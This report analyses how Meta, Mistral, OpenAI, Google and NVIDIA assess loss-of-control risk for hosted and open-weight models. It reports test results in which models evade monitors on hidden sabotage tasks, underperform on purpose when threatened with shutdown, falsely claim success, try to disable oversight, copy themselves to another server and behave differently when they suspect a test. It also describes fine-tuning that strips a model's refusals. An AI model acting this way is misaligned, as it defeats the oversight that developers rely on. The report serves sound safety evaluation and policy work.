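Meta doesn't try to list the harms that loss of control might cause, since it considers many of them unforeseeable. It looks instead at two safeguards that stand in the way of many different harms, and treats the failure of either as a catastrophic outcome:

- **Losing the ability to evaluate models before deployment.** AI could speed up AI research so much that new capabilities appear faster than staff can test for them. Or a model could consistently behave differently in tests and in use.
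- **Losing the ability to monitor models in operation.** A model could disable or corrupt its monitors, or adapt its behaviour so that they don't notice what it is doing.

This approach has an advantage over SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk because a developer can test whether a model evades a monitor but can't easily test whether the evasion will lead to more than 50 deaths. Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if a system stopped performing as intended.

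The framework defers two other failures because Meta considers the research too immature for rigorous tests. One is loss of human oversight capacity, in which people gradually come to rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer review or override its decisions. The other is loss of containment, in which a model copies its own weights out of the company, acquires money or computing power, or replicates itself.

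Meta is open about these gaps, which makes its framework more credible than one that claimed to measure everything. But the Code requires signatories to consider self-replication now, as one of the origins of loss of control. A developer that publishes weights also gives up containment more completely than any other safeguard.

The framework also defers what Meta calls physical autonomy, such as a model directing a swarm of drones or running a water-treatment plant. The hypothetical water-plant accident described earlier would fall partly in this category.

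### Is the risk the same for every kind of release?

Meta says that cyber and weapons risks are more likely to come from hostile use of released models, but that loss of control may occur "with similar probability with any type of deployment", including use inside the company. The framework gives no figures for this claim.

This approach has some merit, because a developer that worried only about public releases would overlook some of the most dangerous situations. A model that training has made deceptive is deceptive wherever it runs. A company's staff may also use its strongest model with the fewest safeguards and give it access to valuable code and large amounts of computing power. The scenario in which AI research outpaces testing is mainly about this internal use.

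But the claim fits poorly with the outcome about monitoring, which Meta describes as "our ability to oversee these systems throughout their operations". If "our" refers to Meta, the company loses this ability over every downloaded copy on release, however well the model behaves. If it refers to whoever runs the model, the risk depends on how well each operator monitors its copy, and many won't monitor at all.

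Test results for Muse Spark show how much this could matter. In SHADE-Arena, a set of 26 challenges, a model has to complete an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. Meta ran each challenge ten times. Without a monitor, Muse Spark completed both tasks in 36.2 percent of runs. It succeeded in 8.8 percent when another AI model watched its actions and answers, and in under 2 percent when the monitor could also read its reasoning.

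If a model with these success rates attempted hidden sabotage in 1 out of 10,000 jobs, it would make 1,000 attempts in 10 million jobs. About 362 would succeed without a monitor, 88 with the basic monitor and fewer than 20 with the stronger one. These numbers show that the same model can be much more dangerous without a monitor, but they don't predict real accidents, because the test tasks are artificial and the researchers told the model to pursue the hidden goal.

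Meta's practice also suggests that the type of deployment matters. Muse Spark Contemplating is a version of the model that coordinates several agents to reason for longer, and Meta offers it only as a chat service. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) rules out the scenarios about monitoring and accelerated research for this deployment because the chat service doesn't give the model the tools it would need. It also leaves out malicious fine-tuning because users can't access the underlying model. These exclusions are reasonable for a chat service but wouldn't be for published weights, which anyone can retrain and connect to tools.

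The framework adjusts its general testing rules for open releases. If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, it will fine-tune the model in the relevant fields to find the upper limit of its capabilities, and it will assume that attackers can fine-tune it too. The cybersecurity section repeats the point about fine-tuning, but the loss-of-control section has no equivalent, such as a promise to check whether light fine-tuning makes a model resist shutdown. A reader could take the general rules to require that check, but Meta doesn't commit to it.

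### How Meta tests for loss of control

Testing has two stages. A model first takes fairly simple tests of capability, which Meta calls checkpoints. They examine whether it can:

- consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more
- underperform on chosen tests when told to, while doing normally on others
- carry out a main task and a conflicting side task at the same time.

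A model that reaches none of these checkpoints is rated "moderate or lower" and needs no specific safeguards. A model that reaches at least one goes on to harder tests, such as doing the work of a senior research engineer at Meta or evading a monitor. A model meets the evasion criterion if Meta can't rule out the ability with reasonable confidence. This rule is sensible because it stops a company from treating an inconclusive test as evidence that a model lacks the ability.

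The later stage also measures propensities. The framework gives two example criteria for accepting the risk. A model should score at least 40 percent on MASK, which measures whether it stays honest under pressure to contradict what it believes. It should also take harmful actions in at most 50 percent of cases on Agentic Misalignment, which places it in situations where such an action would serve its goal or prevent its replacement.

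These limits are unusually concrete for a safety framework, but very loose. A model could choose the harmful action in half of the test cases and still count as acceptable. The test is designed to provoke bad behaviour, which justifies some tolerance, but in Meta's comparison GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Meta also calls the limits illustrative and subject to revision, and treats propensity results as one input to a "holistic assessment".

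The order of the stages leaves a gap for open models. Meta's limits on propensities apply only once a model has reached a capability checkpoint, so a weaker model could score far above 50 percent on Agentic Misalignment and still need no safeguards. That may be acceptable for a hosted model, since Meta can test it again before giving it better tools, but someone who downloads an open model can add those tools without telling Meta.

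If a model did reach the "high" threshold, Meta's planned safeguards would help mainly while Meta hosted it. The safeguards are improved detection systems, safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe), research on keeping models easy to monitor, and ways of tracking how much AI speeds up AI research. The detection systems would stay with Meta after the model was published, though a model that reasons in a readable way could keep that quality, at least until somebody retrained it.

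### Muse Spark's results

Muse Spark is a closed model that powers Meta's AI assistant. Meta rated the model's loss-of-control risk "moderate or lower", mainly because it lacked the necessary capabilities. It solved 42.9 percent of a set of hard software tasks, compared with a reference level of about 50 percent. On machine-learning engineering, it won a medal in 15.8 percent of attempts, compared with a reference level of 60 percent, and typically stopped after about four of the 24 hours allowed.

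The results on propensities were less reassuring. Muse Spark scored 89.1 percent for honesty on MASK, but it took the harmful action in 47.7 percent of cases on Agentic Misalignment, just under the framework's limit of 50 percent. The framework is dated 7 April, and Meta's announcement the next day already reported the conclusions of Muse Spark's safety tests. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Meta chose the limit before or after it knew the score. Meta pointed out that Muse Spark didn't operate as an agent in Meta AI, which made the result less important in practice, but an open-weight release would not have had that restriction.

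Meta extensively tested whether Muse Spark would hide its abilities. It instructed the model to do badly on chemistry and biology questions but normally on general knowledge, and the model's score on the dangerous topics fell by about 32 percentage points. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught more than 90 percent of the cases where it deliberately underperformed, with a false alarm rate below 5 percent.

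The researchers then gave no such instruction and only told the model what was at stake. In the mildest version, they said the evaluation would inform decisions about the model's future, and its reasoning showed signs of strategy in 2.2 percent of cases. In the harshest, they said models that proved too capable would be shut down at once, and the share was 15.2 percent. The model's average score fell by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was statistically significant on two of six datasets. Meta calls this "emerging evidence" of self-directed underperformance but concludes that it doesn't undermine the results on dangerous capabilities.

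An outside tester, Apollo Research, also examined the model. It found that Muse Spark:

- acted covertly in an average of 8 percent of cases without strong pressure to reach a goal, and falsely claimed success in up to 30 percent of impossible coding tasks
- attempted to disable oversight "at significant rates" when it had a strong goal that conflicted with its developers' wishes
- often copied itself to another server and replaced its successor when strongly prompted to pursue its goal.

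The last two tests were simple and artificial, with strong incentives and no realistic monitoring, so they provide little evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. But they show that the deferred containment scenario is specific enough to test. Meta reported the self-copying result but excluded it from the risk rating because it considered the method too immature.

Apollo also found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model, and warned that this made the propensity results hard to interpret. Meta then compared the answers in which Muse Spark mentioned being tested with those in which it didn't. The two groups differed significantly in three evaluations. On AbstentionBench, which includes questions that a model should decline to answer for lack of information, Muse Spark behaved correctly 82 percent of the time when it mentioned a test and 57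 percent when it didn't. Meta cautions that the two groups may differ in other ways, and that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Muse Spark identified cases as possible tests 17.6 percent of the time on public benchmarks, but only 1 percent of the time on Meta's unpublished ones. Its training data may have included material about the public tests, or Meta's own scenarios may have been more realistic. Either explanation gives developers a reason to keep some propensity tests private.

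### A stronger model with better scores

Muse Spark 1.1 (July 2026) is also available to outside developers, who can connect it to tools. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) states that the model solved 24 of 42 hard software tasks at least once, which passed one of the capability checkpoints. After further tests, Meta decided that the model still couldn't carry out AI research reliably over long periods, and the rating remained "moderate or lower".

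| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard software tasks solved | 42.9% | 57% (24 of 42, at least once) |
| Research tasks on which it beat the best human result | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Monitor-evasion challenges on which it beat the human level | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Challenges that require it to discover limits in its surroundings | 4 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Honesty on MASK | 89.1% | 95.7% |
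| Harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment | 47.7% | 1.1% |

The capabilities relevant to loss of control all improved, which increases the risk. On SHADE-Arena, the newer model's success rate was still low, but it completed both tasks in 6.8 percent of runs when the monitor could read its reasoning, up from under 2 percent for its predecessor.

The fall in harmful actions from 47.7 to 1.1 percent in about ten weeks may be less of a success than it appears, because the model mentioned that it was probably in a test in about 79 percent of the Agentic Misalignment runs, and its behaviour differed significantly depending on whether it did. Meta puts the harmful-action rate at about 4 percent "even when aware". That can't be right if all the figures describe the same runs, because 4 percent of 79 percent is more than 3 percent of all runs, well above 1.1 percent.

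Meta may have meant the runs in which the model did *not* mention a test. In that case, the model took harmful actions about 4 percent of the time when it seemed unaware of being tested and about 0.3 percent when it seemed aware. Even the higher rate would be a large improvement on Muse Spark, but the headline score would then understate the problem by a factor of almost four.

Together, Meta's reports contain more detail on loss of control than most safety documents. Meta publishes unflattering results, describes the limits of each method and measures the models' tendencies separately from their capabilities. Almost all of this evidence concerns models that Meta hosts.

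### Muse Glimmer and the argument from weakness

In August 2026 Meta published the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer. The model card places Glimmer outside the framework's definition of "Frontier AI". Meta reports testing it directly for chemical and biological risk, but inferred its "moderate or lower" rating for loss of control from Glimmer being less capable than Muse Spark.

Meta counts a model as Frontier AI if its training took at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 53. A model also counts if it is likely to be more capable in one of the three risk areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models, or if it is likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards. A model outside this definition doesn't need a preparedness report, Meta's name for its full public account of a model's risks. The EU's safety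 duties would still apply to Glimmer if its training exceeded the EU threshold.

There is a logical reason to treat the two kinds of risk differently. Before safeguards, Muse Spark reached the "high" threshold for chemical and biological risk, so being somewhat weaker would not make Glimmer safe in that area. But Muse Spark's loss-of-control rating was already "moderate or lower", so a weaker model seems to deserve the same rating or better.

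The inference is fairly strong for capabilities. If Muse Spark struggles to do two tasks at once while evading a monitor, a generally weaker model will probably struggle more. Meta would still have to show that Glimmer is weaker at the specific skills involved, since a small model trained mainly for agent work could outperform a larger one at using tools. It would also have to allow for retraining and better software after release. The margin is modest, because Muse Spark was only about 7 percentage points below the reference level for software tasks.

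The inference is much weaker for propensities, as Meta's results show. Muse Spark 1.1 is more capable than Muse Spark but took far fewer harmful actions. Muse Spark Contemplating reasons for longer than Muse Spark but scored lower for honesty (82.5 versus 89.1 percent), though Meta suggests that the chat service's system prompt may explain the difference. If a more capable model can behave either better or worse, Glimmer's lower capability doesn't show how it behaves.

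Muse Spark would also be an odd basis for inferring that Glimmer's loss-of-control risk is low, because it scored 47.7 percent on Agentic Misalignment. Meta accepted that score for a chat assistant that didn't act as an agent, but people who download Glimmer can use it as an agent immediately.

Distillation makes the comparison harder still. A small model trained to imitate a larger one may pick up habits that nobody intended to pass on, along with the larger model's skills. It may also lose some good habits. For example, if the imitation data is mostly coding and mathematics, the small model could learn to complete tasks without learning when to stop and ask. Developers usually train the model further after distillation, which can change its behaviour again. A distilled model could therefore be more or less aligned than the larger model, and only testing the finished model can show which.

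The Code's rule for comparing a new model with a safe reference model is similar to Meta's argument but stricter, because it also covers known differences in propensities and new ways the risk could occur. Muse Spark would be a doubtful reference for Glimmer under that rule because it is a hosted model.

None of this shows that Glimmer is dangerous. A model that can't work unsupervised for long may do little harm even if it is badly aligned, and "moderate or lower" may well be the right rating. The weakness is that Meta inferred the rating when it could easily have tested the model. It already runs MASK and Agentic Misalignment on its larger models, and a smaller model takes less compute to test. Meta could have run both tests on Glimmer as released and again after a little harmless retraining, then published the four results.

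Outsiders can now do this themselves. Meta cites independent inspection as a main benefit of open release, along with its aim of putting powerful AI in people's hands. But here outsiders would be doing work that Meta skipped, and any fault they found would already be in copies that Meta can't correct.

### What a larger open release would require

Meta has also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta could not use the argument from weakness if that model is at least as capable as its predecessors. The framework requires Meta to update the preparedness report promptly when it moves a model from closed deployment to open release, because operators can then do more with the model.

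Misuse risks could prevent Meta from publishing the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 before loss of control is considered. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1, without safeguards, reached the "high" threshold for both cyber risk and chemical and biological risk. It reduced the risk with refusals, measures against persistent misuse and long-term analysis of user activity, but none of these safeguards would work reliably once the weights were published. If Muse Spark 1.2 has similar capabilities, Meta's own framework would rule out publishing the weights unless Meta had other safeguards that still work after retraining, or evidence that the danger is lower than it appeared.

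An adequate report on loss of control for an open release would include at least the rate of harmful actions after retraining, the results without a monitor, and an estimate of how the model behaves when it doesn't detect signs of a test. Meta already has the tests it needs to report all three.

A disclosure in August 2026 revealed that a Meta model had breached a company during testing, which is another reason to bring containment into the framework. The breach means that the model acted outside the limits its testers intended. It doesn't by itself prove misalignment, since a model told to attack a practice target can reach a real one because of a mistake in the test setup. The framework has no rated outcome for a model exceeding its testers' limits unless the model also defeats evaluation or monitoring. Meta promises to update a model's report after a major incident and to use serious incidents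 in its threat modelling, so it has a procedure for adding containment as a rated outcome.

### Meta's answers to the six questions

The answers for Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer are very different, although the same company assessed both within a few months.

| Question | Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 (hosted) | Muse Glimmer (open weights) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own tendencies | Yes. Deception and resistance to replacement count as risks apart from misuse. | Only through a general rating for loss of control |
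| Measured propensities | Yes, with several tests and published rates | No. Meta infers the rating from lower capability. |
| Published and retrained versions | Meta tested the hosted models, but the loss-of-control results don't cover hostile retraining. | Not for loss of control |
| Behaviour under test | Yes, in detail | Only indirectly, through the work on Muse Spark |
| A result that stops publication | Partly. The framework has numerical limits, but they are loose and open to revision. | No propensity result could have stopped it, because the rating didn't depend on one. |
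| An independent check | Yes, by Apollo Research for Muse Spark | Only indirectly, through Muse Spark |

Meta also does better than most companies at naming who decides. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a model, request more tests or demand further safeguards, but both work for the company that wants to release it. Meta has also announced a board for releases. This would strengthen its arrangements for stopping publication only if the board could refuse a release and Meta said in advance which results would lead to a refusal.

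Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 get a grade of "measured", as far as the grade applies to models whose weights Meta hasn't published. The July model comes close to "able to change the decision" because the 50 percent limit was public before the model's report appeared. It falls short because Meta describes the limit as an example and says its numerical thresholds inform the risk assessment but don't determine it.

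Muse Glimmer is rated only "named". That may be enough for a model of its size, and Meta does at least give a reason in the card. But of the three models, Glimmer is the only one Meta can't withdraw and the only one whose tendencies it didn't measure.

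## Mistral, OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA

Meta published a loss-of-control rating for its open-weight model, though it inferred the rating from a stronger model. Mistral, OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA don't appear to have published such ratings for their open-weight models. How much this matters depends partly on the law, because the EU's safety duties probably cover only one of the four models compared here.

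### Which of these models the rules cover

Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for each token, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. At six operations per active parameter per token, its training would pass the EU threshold of 10^25 operations after about 32 trillion tokens. Outsiders have to guess whether Mistral trained it on that many. news.at found nothing in the company's documents about the model's classification under the AI Act, and Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives the company zero for disclosing where its training data comes from.

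The model is probably above the threshold, though. Training on 36 trillion tokens, the highest count in the Commission's worked examples, would take 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Mistral Large 2, a much older model, is already on a list of models above the threshold.

| Model | Active parameters | Basis for an estimate | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | 52 billion | Passes the threshold after 32 trillion tokens | Probably |
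| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 5.1 billion | 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 3.8 × 10^24 operations | Probably not |
| Google's Gemma 4 31B (April 2026) | 30.7 billion | Passes the threshold after 54 trillion tokens | Probably not |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super (March 2026) | 12 billion | 25 trillion tokens, or about 1.8 × 10^24 operations | Probably not |

The figure for gpt-oss-120b assumes the chips ran at half their peak speed, as in the Commission's example. Private synthetic data could raise any of these totals, but none of the four companies has published enough to calculate by how much.

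On these numbers, all four models fall well below California's threshold. Mistral Large 4 would have had to train on about 320 trillion tokens to reach it. OpenAI and Google are almost certainly large frontier developers because of their closed models, but SB 53 does not require them to publish transparency reports for open models this small.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral offered a preview of the model through its own service on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. The published version had three more weeks of reinforcement learning than the preview, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Mistral says the extra training improved the model's coding, defensive security work and reasoning efficiency.

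Staging the release this way was useful, but anything Mistral learned from 23 days of live use was about the preview, which differed from the later version. Reinforcement learning is also the kind of training most likely to teach a coding model to pass its checks by cheating, so testing the model afterwards is important. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has the developer run lighter tests after every phase of training that follows the initial run. If Mistral started the extra training when it released the preview, it had about two days left to test the result, though it may have started earlier.

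Mistral signed the whole Code. If the model is above the threshold, Mistral probably had to send the AI Office a Model Report by 6 October and an updated one before releasing the changed version. Both reports would have had to cover loss of control, though the public may never see them.

Mistral doesn't appear to have published a safety framework or a summary of a Model Report. In May 2024, well before the Code existed, it was one of 16 organisations that agreed to publish a framework focused on severe risks, under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes OpenAI, Google, Meta and NVIDIA among the companies that had published one and Mistral among those that had not. The list may be out of date, but Mistral's F for its safety framework in the July 2026 AI Safety Index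 suggests that little had changed by then.

The main safety figure released with the weights is a refusal rate of 96.6 percent, which Mistral calls the highest among open models. news.at describes it as the share of malicious cyberattack requests that the model refuses, while *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* describes it as an average over the public tests JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. The second description is more specific and probably right.

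An average like this can hide a low score on one test. AgentHarm is the only one of the three tests that gives the model tools and asks it to carry out harmful tasks, so it is the most relevant to agents. If Mistral weighted the three tests equally and the model refused everything in the other two, its refusal rate on AgentHarm would be 89.8 percent.

All three tests measure resistance to misuse, so even a perfect score would not address misalignment. That gap matters particularly for this model because its programming and security skills would equip it well to get around its monitoring if it were inclined to. Mistral says it leads open-weight models on two programming benchmarks, and it scores 51 percent on an index of the ability to find, reproduce and repair software vulnerabilities.

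Mistral is fairly frank about misuse, acknowledging that the model could make real attacks easier and saying it adjusted its safeguards accordingly. It also warns companies that run the weights themselves that they don't get the protections on Mistral's own service and need to build their own. In August 2026 Mistral released a tool that could help, a 3-billion-parameter open-weight classifier called Shieldstral that sorts safe content from unsafe. A content filter would catch a request for malware, but it would be much less likely to detect an agent quietly switching off a log.

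The company gives selected partners, such as Orange Cyberdefense, a specialised version of the model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing open and closed models to understand their cyber capabilities. This is a form of outside scrutiny, but it covers only capabilities.

Mistral gives commercial and political reasons for its approach. Co-founder Guillaume Lample says other laboratories focus less on code and cyber defence than Mistral does. Mistral also offers customers independence from American suppliers, which became a stronger selling point in June 2026, when the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither reason explains the missing framework, and neither does cost, since Mistral raised €3 billion in September.

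### OpenAI's framework and the gpt-oss release

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" threshold, at which a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" threshold, at which it could open new routes.

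OpenAI's framework addresses misalignment in two ways, although it isn't one of the three tracked categories. First, OpenAI lists sandbagging, autonomous replication and undermining safeguards as research categories, which it studies without setting a threshold that could hold up a release. Second, it considers misalignment when it reviews the safeguards on a model that has reached a tracked threshold. OpenAI can then argue, for example, that the model can't act autonomously enough to do severe harm, that it reliably follows instructions and human values, or that oversight would catch misaligned behavior.

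A model's tendencies matter to the decision only after its capabilities have crossed a threshold. Meta's checkpoints work similarly. The oversight argument is largely unavailable for open-weight models.

OpenAI took unusual care over the release of gpt-oss-120b. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it for further safety tests, saying that weights can't be pulled back once they are out. The main product of that work was *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI. To estimate how dangerous the model could become in the hands of a skilled and well-funded attacker, they fine-tuned it as such an attacker might, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

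They worked in two steps. First they removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost nothing. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in two fields:

- in biology, on tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser
- in cybersecurity, on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

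The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below "High" in both fields. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. The researchers say these results contributed to the decision to release.

This is a good test of misuse. OpenAI used its own training methods and computing resources, which few attackers could match, and the result could have changed the decision, since a "High" score would have been hard to reconcile with publication. One weakness is that the test uses o3 for comparison, so the conclusion is only as sound as OpenAI's earlier judgement about o3. Better tools and training data could also make the model more capable after release than it was in the test.

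The study didn't test for misaligned tendencies or try to maximise the model's capacity for self-improvement. OpenAI tested that capacity on the ordinary model and found it below "High". gpt-oss-120b solved about 62 percent of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 69 percent for o3.

The omission is a little frustrating because the researchers had already built the models needed for a misalignment test. They had trained one version on thoroughly bad behaviour, months after Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment. Running shutdown and sabotage tests on the original and the two retrained versions would have taken little effort compared with the training, and would have shown whether removing the model's refusals also unintentionally stops it from accepting correction.

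The closest OpenAI came to testing for loss of control was measuring whether its gpt-oss models follow the deploying company's instructions when a user's instructions conflict with them. Both models generally did worse than o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. This bears on whether a company can direct its copy of the model, though a model that gives in to a persuasive user isn't pursuing an aim of its own.

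OpenAI also chose not to directly train the models' step-by-step reasoning to look acceptable, because it wanted operators to be able to read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Such monitoring helps guard against loss of control.

Outside experts, including METR, reviewed the malicious fine-tuning method before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. Developers rarely publish such a count. The reviewers were checking the method for estimating misuse, so their work wasn't an outside check on misalignment.

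In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two versions of the same models retrained to classify content according to a policy the operator writes. They are meant as a safety tool for other systems, and this narrow purpose makes loss of control a smaller concern, though anyone can retrain them for something else.

### Google's framework

Google has the most developed misalignment section of the four. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) uses two kinds of threshold. A "critical capability level" is the point at which a model could contribute to severe harm if Google took no measures against it. A "tracked capability level", new in this version, is a lower point, at which the harm could be significant but not severe.

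Google has a separate tracked level for misalignment, called Stealth and Situational Awareness. A model reaches it when it can discover and use details of its surroundings, and get around basic oversight, well enough that without further safeguards Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". An inconclusive test would therefore count against the model, which puts the burden of proof in the right place.

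Google classes the undermining of human control as less than severe. It reasons that misalignment risks begin at this level and become severe only when models can also speed up or automate AI research, for which it sets two critical levels. The previous version of the framework treated misalignment as an exploratory topic. The new version sets two conditions that must be met before Google accepts the risk.

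The first concerns the model's behaviour in use. Google must find that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level, or that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make significant harm a material risk. The second concerns security against theft and unauthorised changes. Google must find the protection adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies use for similar models, or conclude that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

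That last clause is the framework's exception for open weights. It removes the need to guard the weights but, as written, leaves the first condition in place. A model that reached the misalignment level would therefore still need either working safeguards or good evidence about its propensities before Google could publish it.

Google lists limits on what the model can do, monitoring, auditing and alignment training as safeguards for this purpose. Of these, only alignment training stays with a downloaded copy. In practice, Google would have to rely on evidence that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities and explain why that evidence should hold after strangers have retrained the model. The framework names no tests or figures for this judgement, and its section on misalignment doesn't mention retraining.

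Google also handles comparisons with rival models more carefully than some supporters of open release do. When it assesses misuse, it may consider that other public models are equally capable and less well protected. Its list of factors for misalignment omits this comparison and instead includes the model's own propensities and past incidents. This makes sense because the marginal-risk argument is weaker for misalignment than for misuse.

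### Whether the framework reaches Gemma

All this applies to "frontier AI models", which Google defines as models whose agentic and reasoning abilities approach or exceed those of its other models. Gemma 4 seems to fall outside this definition, because it is a family of small models, the largest with 31 billion parameters, and Google's closed Gemini models are considerably stronger. The framework says Google "may" run a preliminary check on models that aren't at the frontier to see whether they need a full assessment. Google doesn't commit to running this check, and it hasn't announced that it did so for Gemma 4.

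Because the definition is relative to Google's own best model, models outside the framework can become more capable as Gemini improves. Gemma 4 31B scores 84.3 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google assessed under an earlier version of the framework, scored 84.0 percent when it was announced in March 2025. One benchmark can't establish that the two models are equally capable, but whether a model needs assessing would be better decided by its absolute level of capability than by its distance from the latest Gemini.

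Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, states that the model "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as our proprietary Gemini models". It then lists five categories: child sexual abuse material, dangerous content such as instructions for causing harm, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. It reports "major improvements" over earlier Gemma models and "minimal policy violations" but gives no figures.

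For Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, Google DeepMind published a separate report under the framework. The report covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. Google's web page on frontier safety lists Gemini 3 Pro under its safety reports but doesn't mention Gemma. Gemma's card doesn't show results for the evaluations in the Gemini report, even if "the same" evaluations included them. The sentence more likely refers only to content safety. If so, it could easily mislead a company deciding whether to let Gemma work unsupervised.

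Google does encourage that use. It describes Gemma 4 as suited to "highly capable autonomous agents", and the scores in the card support a big improvement over the largest Gemma 3 model:

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Tau2 (using tools to serve customers) | 16.2% | 76.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.1% | 80.0% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 110 | 2150 |

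Google ran Gemma 3 without step-by-step reasoning for this comparison, which exaggerates the gap. Still, a model that completes three out of four customer-service tasks can do a lot on its own, unlike one that fails five out of six. None of the published safety categories concerns a model that takes actions.

To its credit, Google ran its tests without safety filters, which is how most people will run a downloaded copy. However, it reports no tests after retraining. It also published a version of each model that has had only the initial training, so an operator who wants Gemma without its later safety training can use that version instead of having to remove the training.

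Google's reasons for releasing Gemma 4 openly concern developers' freedom. Its executives Clement Farabet and Olivier Lacombe wrote that the company had listened to feedback and wanted to support developers "without restrictive barriers", as quoted in Verdict's *Google unveils Gemma 4 open AI models for diverse hardware use*. The larger models run on a single data-centre chip and the smallest work offline on phones, which benefits privacy and lowers costs.

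For the previous generation, the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) said that Google had yet to receive any reports of malicious use and would investigate any it did receive. Google would learn little about misalignment from such reports.

None of this puts Google in breach of the EU's safety duties if Gemma 4 is below the threshold, as it probably is. Google does seem to accept the lighter duties for general-purpose models. It has published the training data summary that the AI Act requires, which AIAL's assessment, *Gemma 4* (2026), rates as fairly transparent but less useful. Gemma 4 is also likely to remain in use, since Google based CellGemma, a model that predicts how cells respond to drugs, on it in December 2026 (Razzaq, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*, 2026). Any fault in Gemma 4's behavior could carry over into models built on it, though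 a narrow scientific tool has less opportunity to act on it.

### NVIDIA and Nemotron

NVIDIA's framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, gives each model a risk score from 1 to 5 based on what the model can do, what it is for and how autonomously it operates. For models with the two highest scores, staff must carry out a detailed risk assessment and get approval from the head of their business unit.

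The score sensibly counts autonomy, because the same fault does more damage in a model that works alone. But it has no obvious place for findings about a model's propensities. Two models with the same abilities, purpose and autonomy would presumably get the same score, even if one accepted shutdown and the other resisted it. The framework also leaves approval with a manager who is responsible for the product's success.

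Autonomy is hard to score for open-weight models. NVIDIA designed its Nemotron 3 models for companies that build agents, but it doesn't decide how much freedom those agents get. A cautious developer would base the score on the most autonomous use it could reasonably foresee.

The cards for Nemotron models contain standard sections on bias, explainability, privacy, and safety and security, which cover matters such as intended use and restrictions on the data. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published rates of deception, sabotage or resistance to correction for Nemotron 3 Super, or to have explained how the model's risk score affected its release.

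NVIDIA does more than the other three to help outsiders investigate. It has released much of the training data and many of the methods behind the Nemotron 3 family, so a researcher who finds a bad tendency in a model may be able to trace it to its source. With the first of these models, in December 2025, it also released a dataset of agent activity records intended to help companies test the safety of their own agents.

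NVIDIA has also tried to protect guardrails by contract. Under the NVIDIA Open Model License, which it has used for several Nemotron models, users lose their rights if they remove a safety guardrail without replacing it with a comparable one. The clause may influence a large company with lawyers, but it doesn't cover a company that damages the model's behaviour by accident.

Nemotron 3 Super is well below the EU threshold of 10^25 training operations, but a larger model in the family could exceed it. NVIDIA announced the largest version, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with about 50 billion active parameters. A model of that size would pass the threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens. NVIDIA hasn't signed the Code, so it would then have to show the AI Office in some other way that it had assessed loss of control.

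### Their answers to the six questions

| Question | Mistral Large 4 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 31B | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own tendencies | Not in the published material | In the framework, as a research topic and a factor in judging safeguards | In the framework, which probably doesn't apply; not in the card | Only through a score for autonomy |
| Measured propensities | No. Refusal rates only | None for sabotage or resistance to correction | No. Content safety only | None known |
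| Published and retrained versions | No known tests after retraining | Yes for misuse, thoroughly; no for misalignment | Tested without filters, but not after retraining | None known |
| Behaviour under test | Not addressed | Not addressed for misalignment | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| A result that stops publication | None published | Yes for misuse; none for propensities | None for Gemma | Approval needed at high scores, but no stated result |
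| An independent check | Only of cyber capabilities | Yes, of the misuse method | None in the card | None known |

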